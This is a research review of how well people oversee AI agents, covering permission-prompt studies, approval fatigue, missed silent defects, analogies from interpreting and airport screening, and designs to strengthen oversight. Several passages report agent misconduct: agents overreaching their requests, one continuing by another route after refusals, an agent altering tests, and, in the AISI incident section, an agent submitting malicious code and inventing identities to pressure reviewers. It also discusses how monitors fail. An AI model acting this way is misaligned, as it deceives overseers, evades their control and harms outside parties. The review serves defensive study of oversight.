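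The two catch rates also measure different things. A command can be dangerous regardless of what the user thinks, but a user may welcome an action they didn't request. Of the participants who approved everything by hand, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, while 21% let it announce their trip publicly. Excluding the airport call, they blocked 68% of the overreach. Some of the approvals that Yan counts as misses were therefore probably deliberate.

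For a second group, a model screened the actions first. It approved eight required actions and sent the other ten to the participant, including all seven cases of overreach. Participants had the final say and approved 46% of the overreach, even though most of the prompts concerned something they hadn't asked for. The prompts described each action neutrally and gave no warning.

A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which put off most of the decisions until the prompts came. They then approved two thirds of the overreach they saw. The group blocked about 40% of overreach overall, and its members had personally approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead.

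Some of this difference may come from recruitment, since Yan put the last participants in the rules group instead of assigning them at random. But participants in all three groups reported feeling highly in control, including those who blocked the least.

### How developers describe approval fatigue

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners, who described how they respond to permission prompts, and then surveyed 115 others. Of the 107 survey respondents who answered the questions about permissions, 48% said they read prompts carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default. They could choose more than one answer. A third said they had become less careful over time.

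Most of them also said they pay more attention when the risk is higher. About three quarters said they look more closely when an agent tries to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% said they do so when a request is unexpected. If that works, a developer can safely click through many routine prompts. But the planted commands in Anthropic's trial should have triggered this scrutiny, and most testers approved them. Either the testers behaved differently from the developers in the survey, or people overestimate how reliably they notice unusual prompts.

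The interviews suggest how attention fades. One developer worried about permissions at first, but said the requests were so similar that "after that, I stopped caring". Another complained that careful approval defeats the purpose of a fast agent because "every 10 seconds I have to click something". A third had three hours to deliver something and decided to read none of it and just test whether the result worked. That developer made a choice under time pressure, which isn't fatigue in the strict sense, and a rest break would not have changed it.

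Salerno and colleagues conclude that repeated approval is poor evidence of what people want. This is a problem for software that uses past decisions to learn which prompts to skip, because it may mistake a tired user's clicks for what the user wants.

Even when a person refuses a command, an agent can sometimes reach the same result with a different one. One interviewee turned down several requests from an agent while debugging. The agent stopped asking and continued another way, and he could not tell whether it was still within the limits he had meant to set. Experiments that count a blocked command as a success may therefore overstate how much harm a refusal prevents.

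### Why developers seldom watch

An approval prompt at least requires a person to respond. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 developers and found that they rarely watched their agents between prompts, although they were better equipped to do so than most. All of them used agents for professional work at least weekly, and 13 had programmed for seven years or more.

The researchers' main explanation is that the tasks were small, but the developers gave other reasons. One said that watching and criticising every step was "not scalable if I have to move fast", so he agreed a detailed specification with the agent beforehand. Others cared only about the result. Reviewing finished code was also slow, because developers felt they had to recheck all of it after each correction the agent made.

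To save time when they reviewed finished work, they relied on four shortcuts:

- They treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done. One said he looked at the plan and didn't care "what it does in between".
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the code, the agent's explanations and its summaries for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent when they didn't know the subject. One had shipped a feature in a programming language he hadn't known a month earlier.

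Dhanorkar and colleagues see these practices as necessary adaptations to agents that produce more than anyone can read, rather than as laziness. Some developers also sensibly varied how closely they checked the agent's work. One read and approved every line of code that would join a larger system, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes.

In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 69% of respondents said they interrupt, redirect or stop agents during a run. This can be reconciled with the finding that developers rarely watch, because a developer can interrupt after an occasional glance. The survey also took place about a year after the other study, when agents were taking on longer jobs, and it may have attracted people with strong views about permissions. Both studies rely on what people say they do, so neither shows reliably how much developers watch.

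### Testing the shortcuts

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, ran an experiment in which the second shortcut, trusting the tests, was bound to fail. Thirty-six people with at least basic Python skills used a coding agent to write six short functions. Two of the agent's solutions were correct, two failed the provided tests, and two passed them but contained a silent defect. The researchers had told participants that the tests covered only basic functions. Participants could take their time, reread the code and run it with their own examples.

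They fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had results, or 39%. The researchers traced how far each attempt got:

| Step reached | Number of tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more by other routes, such as reading the code and editing it directly.

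Nearly all participants checked something, but many of their checks could not have found the fault. In one task, the agent had to total a customer's charges and ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example wouldn't necessarily reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. Participants had to consider that the agent might mishandle refunds before any test could help. In five tasks, people produced a result that showed the fault but didn't understand what it meant.

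Participants' confidence was a poor sign of whether they had caught the defect. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed it, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Time spent was a better sign, as they averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes where they didn't. They also spent a larger share of their time not typing in the successful tasks, probably because they were reading and thinking. Measures of gaze and heart activity did not reliably separate success from failure, so an employer could not easily use them to tell whether an overseer was really checking.

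A visible failure seemed to make people more alert, but perhaps only briefly. When a silent defect came straight after a task that had failed its tests, participants fixed 12 of 24. When one correct task came in between, they fixed 1 of 11. Only six people contributed to the second figure, and the defects varied greatly in difficulty, so the contrast may be exaggerated. It fits the finding that people quickly adapt to how often faults have recently occurred.

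People in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment missed most of the silent defects, even though two thirds of the agent's solutions were faulty and nobody had to keep up with a running agent. Slowing an agent down or letting people review its work afterwards removes the time pressure, but they still need to know what to look for. Knowledge probably helps. The seven advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects and the six beginners fixed 17%, though these groups are small.

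Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, studied how people oversee an agent while it is still running. Twelve employees of a large technology company used a web-browsing agent for three tasks at once. They could edit its plan, watch the browser, take over and approve important actions. Of the 31 attempts that finished without running out of time or hitting technical problems, 16 ended with a wrong result.

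One participant read in the agent's log that it had added three items to a restaurant order and believed it, although the browser on the same screen correctly showed only two. The researchers later gave 12 other people a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. These participants found errors faster with the display, but their overall accuracy hardly changed, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right.

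### A reviewer who refused

Human review sometimes stops an agent. The *Incident Report* (2026) from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, describes a July test of agents' hacking skills. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off some of their safeguards. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent submitted harmful code to a public software project and used invented identities to press for its acceptance. The project's maintainer rejected the code.

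SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) describes how a university student read the proposed code, recognised it as malicious and warned the maintainer. Two accounts run by the agent argued with him. He didn't know he was dealing with an AI and began to doubt his own judgement. He then ran the code in an isolated environment, used an AI model to help evaluate it and confirmed that it was malicious. The maintainer closed the proposal.

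The student was reviewing a finished contribution, not overseeing an agent live, and the contribution couldn't affect the project until the maintainer accepted it. The student could take as long as he needed, and running the code gave him evidence that didn't depend on the agent's account of it. A developer with an agent's next prompt already waiting has much less chance to resolve a doubt this way. One successful review also doesn't show how many similar contributions other reviewers accept.

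Nobody at AISI was watching the agent closely enough to stop it. The unauthorised activity began on 25 July, and the institute's general security monitoring detected unusual network traffic on 28 July. Staff then ended all the runs within about an hour. AISI admits that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on "human vigilance rather than a technical barrier". It is now adding automated monitoring that can block an agent's actions during a test.

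## How far the interpreter evidence applies to AI oversight

The argument from interpreters to people overseeing AI agents has four steps:

1. Simultaneous interpreters handle a fast stream of information under high cognitive load.
2. Live aids improve their results.
3. A person overseeing an AI agent runs into the same limits.
4. Live aids should therefore improve oversight too.

Few researchers would dispute that interpreters work under high load. There is good evidence that live aids help them with numbers and technical terms, and weaker evidence that the aids help with the message as a whole. Overseers face the same limits only partly. The conclusion that live aids would help overseers too also depends on an unstated assumption that software can pick out what an overseer needs to see as easily as it picks out a number in a speech.

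### How strong the interpreting studies are

*AI-Enhanced Tools in Interpreting Practice* (Huang, Wang and Xu, 2026) reviews 53 studies of AI tools for interpreters. The studies concentrate on students and on simultaneous interpreting between English and Chinese. Results were often positive or mixed, and varied with the type of tool. Many researchers did not report how large the effects were, whether they had enough participants to detect them, or how accurate and fast the tool was. When a tool performs poorly and its accuracy wasn't recorded, readers can't tell whether the idea was bad or only the software. *Investigating the role of AI-enabled speech recognition in remote public service interpreting* (2026) adds that research has neglected public service interpreting in favour of conference interpreting.

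A separate review of 46 studies also found mixed evidence on whether speech recognition helps or disrupts simultaneous interpreting. In tests from the same project, four speech recognisers, including Zoom's and InterpretBank's, all got worse at numbers and technical terms as the speech became harder. These aids therefore become less reliable when interpreters need them most. Desmet and colleagues and Prandi used simulated displays, which could not fail in this way.

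The weaknesses of these studies don't all bias the results in the same direction. Students have more room to improve than professionals, which exaggerates the benefit of an aid, but testing first-time users may understate the benefit, because they may do better once they are used to the aid.

Du and Muñoz Martín (2025), in *Interpreters in the loop*, tried to test the tool InterpretBank in more realistic conditions. Their 22 Chinese master's students worked remotely and interpreted three 13-minute English talks on popular science. Before each talk, they spent two and a half hours compiling a glossary, then had half an hour to study a revised version containing every term the researchers would score. After the first talk, 12 of them learned to use InterpretBank, while the other ten used Excel and attended a workshop on search techniques. The researchers deliberately left out InterpretBank's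 speech recognition, so students had to type to find a term.

Between the first talk and the third, the InterpretBank group's share of correct terms rose from 19.8% to 50.4%. The Excel group's share also rose, from 22.2% to 37.7%, so about half of the InterpretBank group's improvement would probably have happened without the tool. Without a comparison group, the researchers might have credited InterpretBank with all of it. The Ghent and Surrey experiments had no comparison group, and everyone in them used the aid last.

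In the third talk, the InterpretBank users still left out 40% of the terms, although all of them were in the glossary. When a search found a term, they translated it correctly about nine times out of ten. But 28% of their searches failed, probably often because of typing mistakes, and they made only about 15 searches each during a talk with 39 difficult terms. An overseer who has to open a panel or type a question to get help may also go without it when busy.

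Du and Muñoz Martín also asked five raters to judge the interpreting as a whole, without set criteria. The raters' agreement was 0.016, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The experiment therefore offers good evidence about terms but almost none about whether listeners would have understood more. The paper also gives conflicting accounts of whether InterpretBank's advantage grew or shrank between the second and third talks, so it is unclear whether practice with the tool increases the benefit.

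### Where the two jobs differ

An interpreter puts an aid's output, such as a number on the screen, straight into the sentence they are already saying. An overseer produces nothing, so an aid can help only by changing their decision, which is nearly always to let the agent carry on. Interpreters' aids also work largely by taking over hearing and remembering. Help with remembering is less useful to a developer, who can scroll back to an earlier command. The developer's problem is more often that they have no reason to look closely or don't know enough to recognise a wrong answer.

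Difficult items are also far more frequent in interpreting. Du and Muñoz Martín's talks contained about one every 20 seconds. If one in 1,000 of an agent's actions is dangerous and the agent acts every two seconds, its overseer encounters a dangerous action about every 33 minutes, one-hundredth as often. This makes faults easier to miss and gives overseers less practice with the aid. A developer could use the aid for weeks without learning whether it works when something goes wrong.

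Software can recognise a number by its form without understanding the speech, but it cannot recognise a dangerous action this way. Deleting a folder may be exactly what the user asked for, and changing one digit in a test may ruin a project. An aid that highlights dangerous actions has to assess what each action would do, and if it does this well, a company may prefer to let it block them without human approval. The closest equivalent to a display of numbers would mark plain facts, such as that a command reaches a remote server or that an expected test result has changed, and the overseer would still have to decide whether they matter.

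Interpreters also hear the speaker directly, even when they have a text. In *How do trainee interpreters manage cognitive problem triggers in simultaneous interpreting*, Ma and Wang had 15 trainees interpret from English into Chinese with the speaker's script in front of them. The trainees used the script most intensively when the speech was full of numbers. When the speaker departed from the script, they looked at it less and switched more often between it and the video. Most said the departures had disrupted them.

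A developer who has approved an agent's plan is in a similar position when the agent abandons it to the trainee interpreters when the speaker left the script. But the trainees could hear the change without checking for it, whereas the developer has to compare the agent's actions with the plan.

Speech also has a natural speed limit. The interpreting experiments on pace mostly use speeches of roughly 100 to 160 words a minute, and interpreters can still work at the top of that range, though less accurately. An agent can produce text many times faster, and these experiments don't show how well people would perform at such speeds or whether an aid would still help them.

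Finally, interpreting research offers no guidance on a source that works against the person checking it, because speakers normally want their interpreters to understand them. A politician may lie to an audience, but the interpreter only has to convey the lie. Speakers also make innocent mistakes. Arzik Erzurumlu (2026), in *Beyond linguistic fluency*, describes interpreting Donald Trump live at a NATO summit when he called Iran the "Islamic Republic of Japan". Someone who has followed the rest of the speech can usually tell what the speaker meant, but an agent's misleading statement may fit everything around it. In the UK AI Security Institute's July test, an agent invented identities to argue for its harmful code.

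### People who correct machines as they run

Some language workers do jobs closer to overseeing an agent. Broadcasters such as the BBC produce live subtitles with respeakers, who listen to a programme and repeat it, with punctuation, to a speech recogniser trained on their voice. In *A Semi-Automated Live Interlingual Communication Workflow Featuring Intralingual Respeaking* (Korybski, Davitti and colleagues, 2022), four professionals respoke three speeches from the European Parliament, and all four reached the 98% accuracy that the industry expects. The researchers put the best respeaker's text through machine translation, and the result was about as accurate and complete as the work of the Parliament's interpreters.

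This test was small and favourable because it used only three speeches and the best of four respeakers. Respeakers also help the machine mainly by giving it better input. *Human Agency in Live Subtitling through Respeaking* describes how they strategically reformulate what they hear before the software turns it into text. Like interpreters, they are always producing output, so their success is weak evidence about people who mostly watch a system work.

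Chen and Kruger (2024), in *Visual processing during computer-assisted consecutive interpreting*, examined how much people monitor a speech recogniser while they respeak. In consecutive interpreting, the interpreter waits for the speaker to finish before translating. The students in the study first respoke the speech, repeating it to the recogniser in the original language while the transcript appeared on the screen. They then translated the speech aloud with the transcript and a machine translation side by side.

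Even after ten weeks of training in the method, the students spent less than 4% of their looking time on the transcript while they respoke, according to *Visual Processing during Computer-Assisted Consecutive Interpreting*, a case study from SR Research, the company that made the eye-tracker. Students who looked at the transcript more also respoke better, which suggests that monitoring could be important. But the students who found respeaking easiest may have had more attention to spare for the transcript, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

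After the speech ended, the students spent 48% to 63% of their looking time on the machine translation and only 17% to 29% on the transcript of the original. They relied mainly on the finished-looking draft even when they had no speaker to keep up with. A developer who reads an agent's summary and only glances at the changed files does much the same.

The nearest match to live oversight is an experiment in which people corrected automatic captions as they appeared. Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann (2025), in *Communication Access Real-Time Translation Through Collaborative Correction of Automatic Speech Recognition*, had 60 people, mostly computer science students, work in groups of three to correct the captions of a ten-minute German science video that they could not pause. Another 15 people watched the video without captions or any task.

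The groups of three editors reduced the word error rate from 9.3% to 6.2%. In a video of 1,381 words, that meant going from about 128 errors, or one every five seconds, to about 86. These errors were easy by the standards of agent oversight because they were frequent, the editors could hear the right word, and correcting one carried no risk of wasting anyone's work. The editors had little training, so professionals would probably do better. The editors may also have chosen to correct the errors that mattered most, which a simple count would not show.

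Correcting the captions took much of the editors' attention away from the video. On a version of the NASA questionnaire, they rated their load at 44 out of 100, compared with 13 for people who only watched. They also averaged fewer correct answers to questions about the video, 4 compared with 5.5. Thirty-three editors said they could not follow the content at all, and 22 said they had listened and read for errors instead of meaning. A developer who checks every command for mistakes could similarly lose track of whether the run as a whole makes sense.

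Kuhn and colleagues also tried different ways of sharing the work. In some groups, two of the three editors heard the sound 10 or 20 seconds late, so that they could catch what the first had missed. In others, the editors took turns with separate stretches of text. No arrangement was clearly more accurate than letting everyone edit freely, but five groups per arrangement could have been too few to detect a modest benefit.

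Clevercast's *Real-time Correction for AI Captions and Speech* describes a commercial service with an online "Correction Room" where people fix AI captions during a broadcast. Romero-Fresco and Fresno note in *The accuracy of automatic and human live captions in English* that speech recognition now produces some live captions without human help.

Interpreters may soon supervise whole translations in this way. *The Loop We Didn't Choose* (Vlachopoulos, 2026) discusses a survey of 49 experienced interpreters, many of whom expect their profession to shift towards supervising and checking AI. The World Health Organization allows AI interpreting only in internal meetings under strict human supervision. Vlachopoulos warns that people disengage from a machine that is usually right, and that skill in interpreting does not by itself make someone a good supervisor.

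His examples do not fully support his warning. In one broadcast, automatic captions conveyed only 16% of what people said, but nobody was there to correct them, so the case doesn't show the limits of a human supervisor. He gives no figures for how many errors a supervising interpreter catches.

For now, a person supervising a machine interpreter would probably have many errors to correct. Korybski, Figiel and colleagues (2026), in *Experimenting with Machine Interpreting in the PL-EN Language Pair*, tested two commercial systems alongside professionals and students at a simulated conference in June 2025, and both systems made more errors than the students. But the technology is improving. Fantinuoli (2026), in *Bridging the Usability Gap*, reports that some systems now approach human accuracy on standard tests, though they still serve users much less well. As errors become rarer, supervising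 a machine interpreter will become more like watching a reliable agent.

The errors will also be of a different kind. In a comparison of English-to-Greek interpreting that Vlachopoulos describes, the human interpreter made 49 errors, mostly omissions. The AI system made 28, including mistranslations and wrong terms but no omissions. A listener may notice a gap or a hesitation, but has no such cue when a fluent sentence is false. An overseer faces the same problem with the agent that tidily alters a test.

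An aid can help people judge a machine's work, at least when they have time. Medical Xpress' *Reliable emergency room translations might be job for humans, AI together* (2024) reports on an experiment in which 65 English-speaking physicians assessed machine translations meant for Chinese-speaking patients. Some had software that estimated the quality of each translation. It helped them decide more appropriately which translations to show patients, but it did not eliminate errors. This supports aiding overseers more directly than most of the interpreting research does, because the physicians had to accept or reject a machine's output, although they did not have to do so live.

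### Which findings carry over

A finding about interpreters is most likely to apply to overseers if its cause is present in both jobs and research outside interpreting supports it. By that standard, the evidence on how live aids go wrong is more likely to apply than the evidence on how much they help.

| Finding about interpreters | How well it applies | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| People repeat an aid's mistakes | Well | Students in a flight simulation also followed wrong recommendations that their gauges contradicted |
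| An aid can improve the displayed items while people lose other content | Well | The caption editors fixed words and lost track of the subject |
| Accuracy falls as the material arrives faster | Well, but the amount is unknown | Overseers also need time for each judgement, but agents can go far beyond the speeds tested |
| Displays of numbers and terms greatly improve accuracy | Weakly | Dangerous actions are rarer and harder for software to identify |
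| Work deteriorates after about half an hour | Weakly | Watchers also decline, but probably for different reasons |
| Interpreters can cope with an aid that is two or three seconds late | Not at all | That limit depends on memory for speech, while an overseer's depends on how soon harm becomes irreversible |
| Interpreters can use the speaker's voice to catch an aid's mistakes | Not at all, unless the overseer has separate evidence | An agent's commentary comes from the same model as its actions |

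The size of the benefit is the least safe finding to apply to AI oversight. A display helped the students in Ghent a great deal, but they knew that every number mattered and had to say each one. If a display marks an agent's changes to tests, the developer still has to notice the mark, open the file and work out whether the new answer is right. Even if the display helped developers notice changes as much as it helped the students, it could prevent few faults, because most of Dissanayake and colleagues' participants checked the agent's code and still missed the silent defects.

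## Which arrangements make human oversight more reliable

Besides changing what an overseer sees on the screen, developers and employers can change which decisions reach the overseer, who shares the work and how long a shift lasts. Researchers have proposed or tried seven such arrangements, mostly in jobs other than overseeing AI agents.

### Approving plans and irreversible actions

A person who approves one plan and a few irreversible actions can spend minutes on each decision instead of seconds. They also tend to get more information. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, finds that plans and file edits come with the most information, while most prompts show only a single raw command. A raw command may not reveal what the agent will do. The command "python3 setup.py", an example from *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*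 (2026), looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code that file contains.

Users reject plans far more often than single actions, though that doesn't show how many faulty plans they catch. Yan's participants who set rules in advance stopped less overreach than those who judged each action as it came, which is some evidence against deciding early. But plans may do better than advance rules, because a plan for a particular job is more specific than a rule about deleting things.

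An approved plan can still leave open whether the agent may change a test's expected answer. Under the procedure in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026), the agent would look for such ambiguities before it starts, and ask the developer about any that matter before doing work that depends on them. It would also review its results before reporting back. The weakness is that the agent conducts these reviews itself, so it won't ask about editing a test if it sees nothing ambiguous about doing so.

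Salerno and colleagues suggest that prompts show whether the user could undo an action, and require an extra confirmation if not. *ReplayRCA* (2026) uses a similar checkpoint in a test of oversight. Before each irreversible action, a supervisor sees the task, what the agent has done so far and the pending action, and can replace one action per run. The test penalizes both needless interventions and missed mistakes, so the supervisor faces much the same dilemma as a developer. But the supervisor is an AI model, so the test can't show how well people would use the checkpoint.

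Any list of serious actions also misses harm caused by a combination of actions that are harmless on their own. An agent with permission to read customer records, write reports and email suppliers could email a supplier a report full of customer records. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes a display that organises earlier actions around their combined effect instead of listing them by time.

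### Sending doubtful cases to a person

An automated check can settle the cases where its confidence is high and pass the rest to a person. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this on fact-checking at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity*. An AI fact-checker and human raters recruited online judged the accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini model. The AI judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, and the raters' majority vote was correct for 80.6%.

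The researchers ran the AI 50 times on each sentence and used the agreement between runs as a measure of its confidence. Where agreement was 62% or lower, they replaced the AI's answer with the raters' vote. This required human work on only 280 sentences, 15% of the total. The raters were right on 71.3% of these and the AI on 60.5%, so overall accuracy rose to 89.3%, a gain of about 30 correct answers. The true gain is probably a little smaller, because the researchers chose the cut-off that worked best on these same sentences.

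Later results are less encouraging. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), combining human and AI judgements improved accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points over AI alone. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) used 3,957 items closer to safety work, including unsafe plans by agents and deceptive answers by models. The tasks were deliberately chosen to be hard for AI. An AI model was right on 65.3% of the items, and committees of three people were right on 62.5%.

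The committees were right on 12.7% of items where the model was wrong, so someone who always knew which answer to trust would have scored 78%. The researchers tried to approach that score using 260 combinations of tasks, people, models and confidence measures. Even with the best selection rule for each combination, the average score was 0.3 points lower than always using the better of the two. A selection rule based on confidence can't send a person the cases in which the model is confidently wrong, so if the check passes an altered test with high confidence, the developer isn't alerted.

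Still, Shi and colleagues' data give a good reason to keep a person involved instead of adding a second model, because the errors of two AI models overlapped more than those of a model and a person.

Anthropic has stopped users from overruling the check on some actions. The check never approves sending code or passwords to an outside destination, even if the user asks. To do that, the user has to leave automatic mode or run the command personally.

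### Showing evidence instead of verdicts

When a person reviews a doubtful case, an aid can show them the facts, a conclusion or both. Jain and colleagues compared these options on sentences on which the AI had low confidence. They divided raters into ten groups averaging 72 people. One group worked without help, and the others saw different parts of the AI's work.

Showing raters search results and quoted evidence, but not the AI's verdict, raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, they scored 64.0%, about the same as unaided raters (61.5%). Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict reached 86% when the AI was right, but did significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. A verdict with a confidence score caused the same overreliance, even though the researchers had warned raters that the AI could make mistakes. Showing two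 opposing arguments made no clear difference either way.

As the raters gained practice, their unaided accuracy across all the sentences rose from 75.1% to 82.7%, and evidence stopped helping. Help that included verdicts and confidence scores then made them worse overall. The study's best result, 91.3% overall accuracy, came from passing doubtful sentences to raters who had evidence, compared with 89.3% for unaided raters in an earlier round. But unaided raters reached 90.3% in a later round, so some of that improvement may have come from experience.

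The raters averaged about 14 sentences an hour, or roughly four minutes each, and nothing went ahead while they were thinking. Someone overseeing a live agent could use evidence this way only if the agent waited.

Shi and colleagues tested two aids that supplied answers. One offered three possible answers with short reasons, and the other split the task into parts and usually filled in most of them. On questions that the AI got wrong, committees with the aids were accurate 21% or 22% of the time, compared with about 36% for unaided committees. Committees with the aids also identified fewer of a set of detailed unsafe agent plans, at 81.2% and 84.9%, compared with 89.7% for unaided committees. They judged safe plans more accurately, which suggests that the aids made people more willing to approve plans. The researchers do not treat these differences between groups as proof that the aids caused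 them.

Evidence must also be able to expose the fault. In *From Review to Reuse* (2026), people reviewed an agent's finished work using a diagram of its steps. The diagram helped when the mistake was in the steps, but helped little when the agent had put something wrong in a CV. For the altered test, useful evidence would be the old and new expected answers next to the requirement they are supposed to meet. A message that all tests now pass would be true but wouldn't expose the fault, because the agent changed the test. Dissanayake and colleagues conclude that people need help to recognise when the evidence can't support the conclusion they are about to draw.

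### Adding a second person

Russello and Carbutto's pilot compared an interpreter's partner with software. Eight students in Rome interpreted a nine-minute speech containing 64 numbers while a fellow student wrote the numbers down. For eight others, InterpretBank's speech recognition displayed the numbers on a screen.

The paper reports a higher error rate with a partner (55.6%) than with the software (50%), but fewer total errors (249 with a partner and 257 with the software), so neither was clearly better. Nobody interpreted the speech unaided, so the experiment can't show how much either one helped.

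The two groups made different mistakes. Students with a partner often skipped complicated numbers such as 11.274 million, perhaps because the partner hadn't managed to write them down. Students with the software at least said "11 million", but they got the order of magnitude wrong more often (16 times versus 10), nearly always where the software had garbled or shortened the number. The software was also 4.2 seconds late on average and once almost 19 seconds late, much longer than interpreters can comfortably wait.

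A partner in the booth takes over part of the job. A second overseer could do the same, for instance by tracking what the task requires while the first reads the agent's actions. Alternatively, both could judge the same action separately. In Jain and colleagues' fact-checking study, individual raters were right 75.1% of the time, and a majority vote, with an average of 5.5 raters per sentence, was right 80.6% of the time. Gaining those 5.5 percentage points takes a lot of extra labour, so it makes sense only for serious decisions.

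The raters also worked independently. A second approver who knows that a colleague has already approved the action, or who reads the same misleading commentary, may add little. Mitchell and colleagues also say that the overseer shouldn't benefit when the agent's work is approved.

### Rotating overseers and planting faults

Airport security officers search X-ray images for things that are hardly ever there, and European rules let them do this for only 20 minutes before they take a break or change tasks. Buser (2023), in *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, reports two tests of whether they need to stop so soon.

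In a laboratory study, 71 professional screeners each inspected images for an hour, either with a ten-minute break every 20 minutes or without breaks. Both groups detected threats as well at the end as at the start, but the group without breaks reported more distress. Then, for four months, 22 screeners at an airport could work for up to an hour at a time and stop whenever they felt tired. Their sessions averaged about 35 minutes, and their detection rate fell over a session only when they were working through images quickly. Because they could stop early, the result doesn't show how a compulsory hour would affect detection.

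Airport baggage screeners decide on every bag, so their work is closer to answering permission prompts than to watching an agent run. Regular breaks seem to protect their well-being more than their accuracy. Rotation is also harder when overseeing agents, because someone who takes over in the middle of a run has to find out what the agent has been doing, while a screener can mostly judge each bag by itself.

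Airports also plant faults, using software that adds the image of a weapon or bomb to about 3% of bags and immediately tells screeners whether they caught it. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million of these images, shown to 728 screeners over four years. They compared the screeners' scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on the planted images had almost 50% higher odds of passing a covert test.

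Planted faults can therefore reveal who is checking. It is less certain that they make people better at finding real faults, because every screener in the study saw planted ones, leaving no comparison group. Buser and colleagues found that a rough comparison between people takes about 100 planted images per person, and a score that affects someone's job takes about 200. A developer who answers 100 prompts a day, three of them planted, would need nearly seven working weeks to reach 100 planted prompts.

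People may also learn to recognise planted images. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, found that about one in six looked artificial, such as a bomb that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe. The effect on detection was small. They estimate that screeners would have missed 12.8% of the planted threats instead of 11.7% if none had been oddly aligned with the other things in the bag. Buser and colleagues mention another danger, that a screener who learns that a suspicious item wasn't planted may assume the bag is safe.

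A planted command must be harmless, as it was in Anthropic's trial, and the faults would have to vary so that people don't learn to look for only one kind. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that missing a planted fault could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. But they warn that employers might use the records to judge staff, who would then work to raise their scores.

### Adjusting to the overseer's load

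How much a person can check depends on how busy they are and how fast the agent acts. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) proposes a system that takes this into account for sailors who monitor a submarine's computer network. The network has nearly a thousand devices, and the sailor monitoring it also helps track other vessels and plan the use of weapons. Some security alerts never clear, so sailors learn to ignore the display.

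The proposed system estimates load from data that the submarine already records. Tracking more than 15 vessels would count as high load, for example, and so would three manoeuvres in an hour. The system weighs this against the risk of each alert and picks one of four responses:

- handle the alert automatically and keep a record;
- ask the sailor to check the riskiest step in the AI's reasoning;
- ask the sailor to check all of the reasoning;
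- send the alert to specialists on shore, if the submarine can communicate.

The design sends the sailor fewer alerts as load rises. This is risky because a submarine is often busiest when an intrusion would do the most damage. The design therefore estimates exposure to attack separately from load and alerts the sailor more readily when outside connections are active. To prevent complacency, it also keeps every hidden alert for a later audit and regularly makes the sailor review some alerts that it would otherwise have handled itself.

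The system's central claim is that conditions on board predict how well people review alerts. Conklin and colleagues call this a hypothesis. They have not tested the system on sailors, and they say the load thresholds still need calibration.

The number of agents running or the pace of their actions could replace the submarine's data in estimating how busy a developer is. But an agent that could make its overseer look busy could reduce the scrutiny of its own work, so the estimate should depend on things the agent can't influence. Conklin and colleagues similarly leave out how fast the display changes because an attacker might manipulate it. Unlike a network attack, a coding agent can also wait, and holding its serious actions until the developer has time would be safer than hiding them.

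### Adding friction and practice

Mitchell and colleagues propose slowing some decisions down. An overseer might have to record their view before seeing the agent's recommendation, or answer a question such as "what evidence would change your mind?" before approving something serious. The agent could also present several options instead of one to accept or reject. Overseers would regularly do the underlying work without AI to keep their skills, and would learn to notice when their attention is slipping.

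Green noted that some experiments support making people decide first, but those experiments concerned advice, not oversight of a running agent. The evidence for practice is more indirect. Better programmers found more of the silent defects in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, and a course taught interpreters to use captions more flexibly. But Mitchell and colleagues give no evidence that regular exercises maintain an overseer's skills.

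The main objection to adding friction is that users will turn it off. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge early evidence that people dislike systems that reduce overreliance. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, often because the alternative was hundreds of prompts in a session. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants said they clicked "Always Allow" simply to get rid of prompts. If a safeguard annoys users so much that they remove it, they are worse off than with a milder one they would have kept.

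*Options, Not Clicks* offers a partial solution by making the "Always Allow" shortcut safer, applying it only within a set boundary instead of to everything a tool can do. Participants used the option more often than in the ordinary version, but each click permitted less. Anthropic similarly ignores users' broadest permission rules in automatic mode. Employers can also help, because developers whose pay or deadlines depend on output have a strong reason to turn off checks that slow them down. Mitchell and colleagues propose replacing targets that discourage careful checking with rewards for good oversight.

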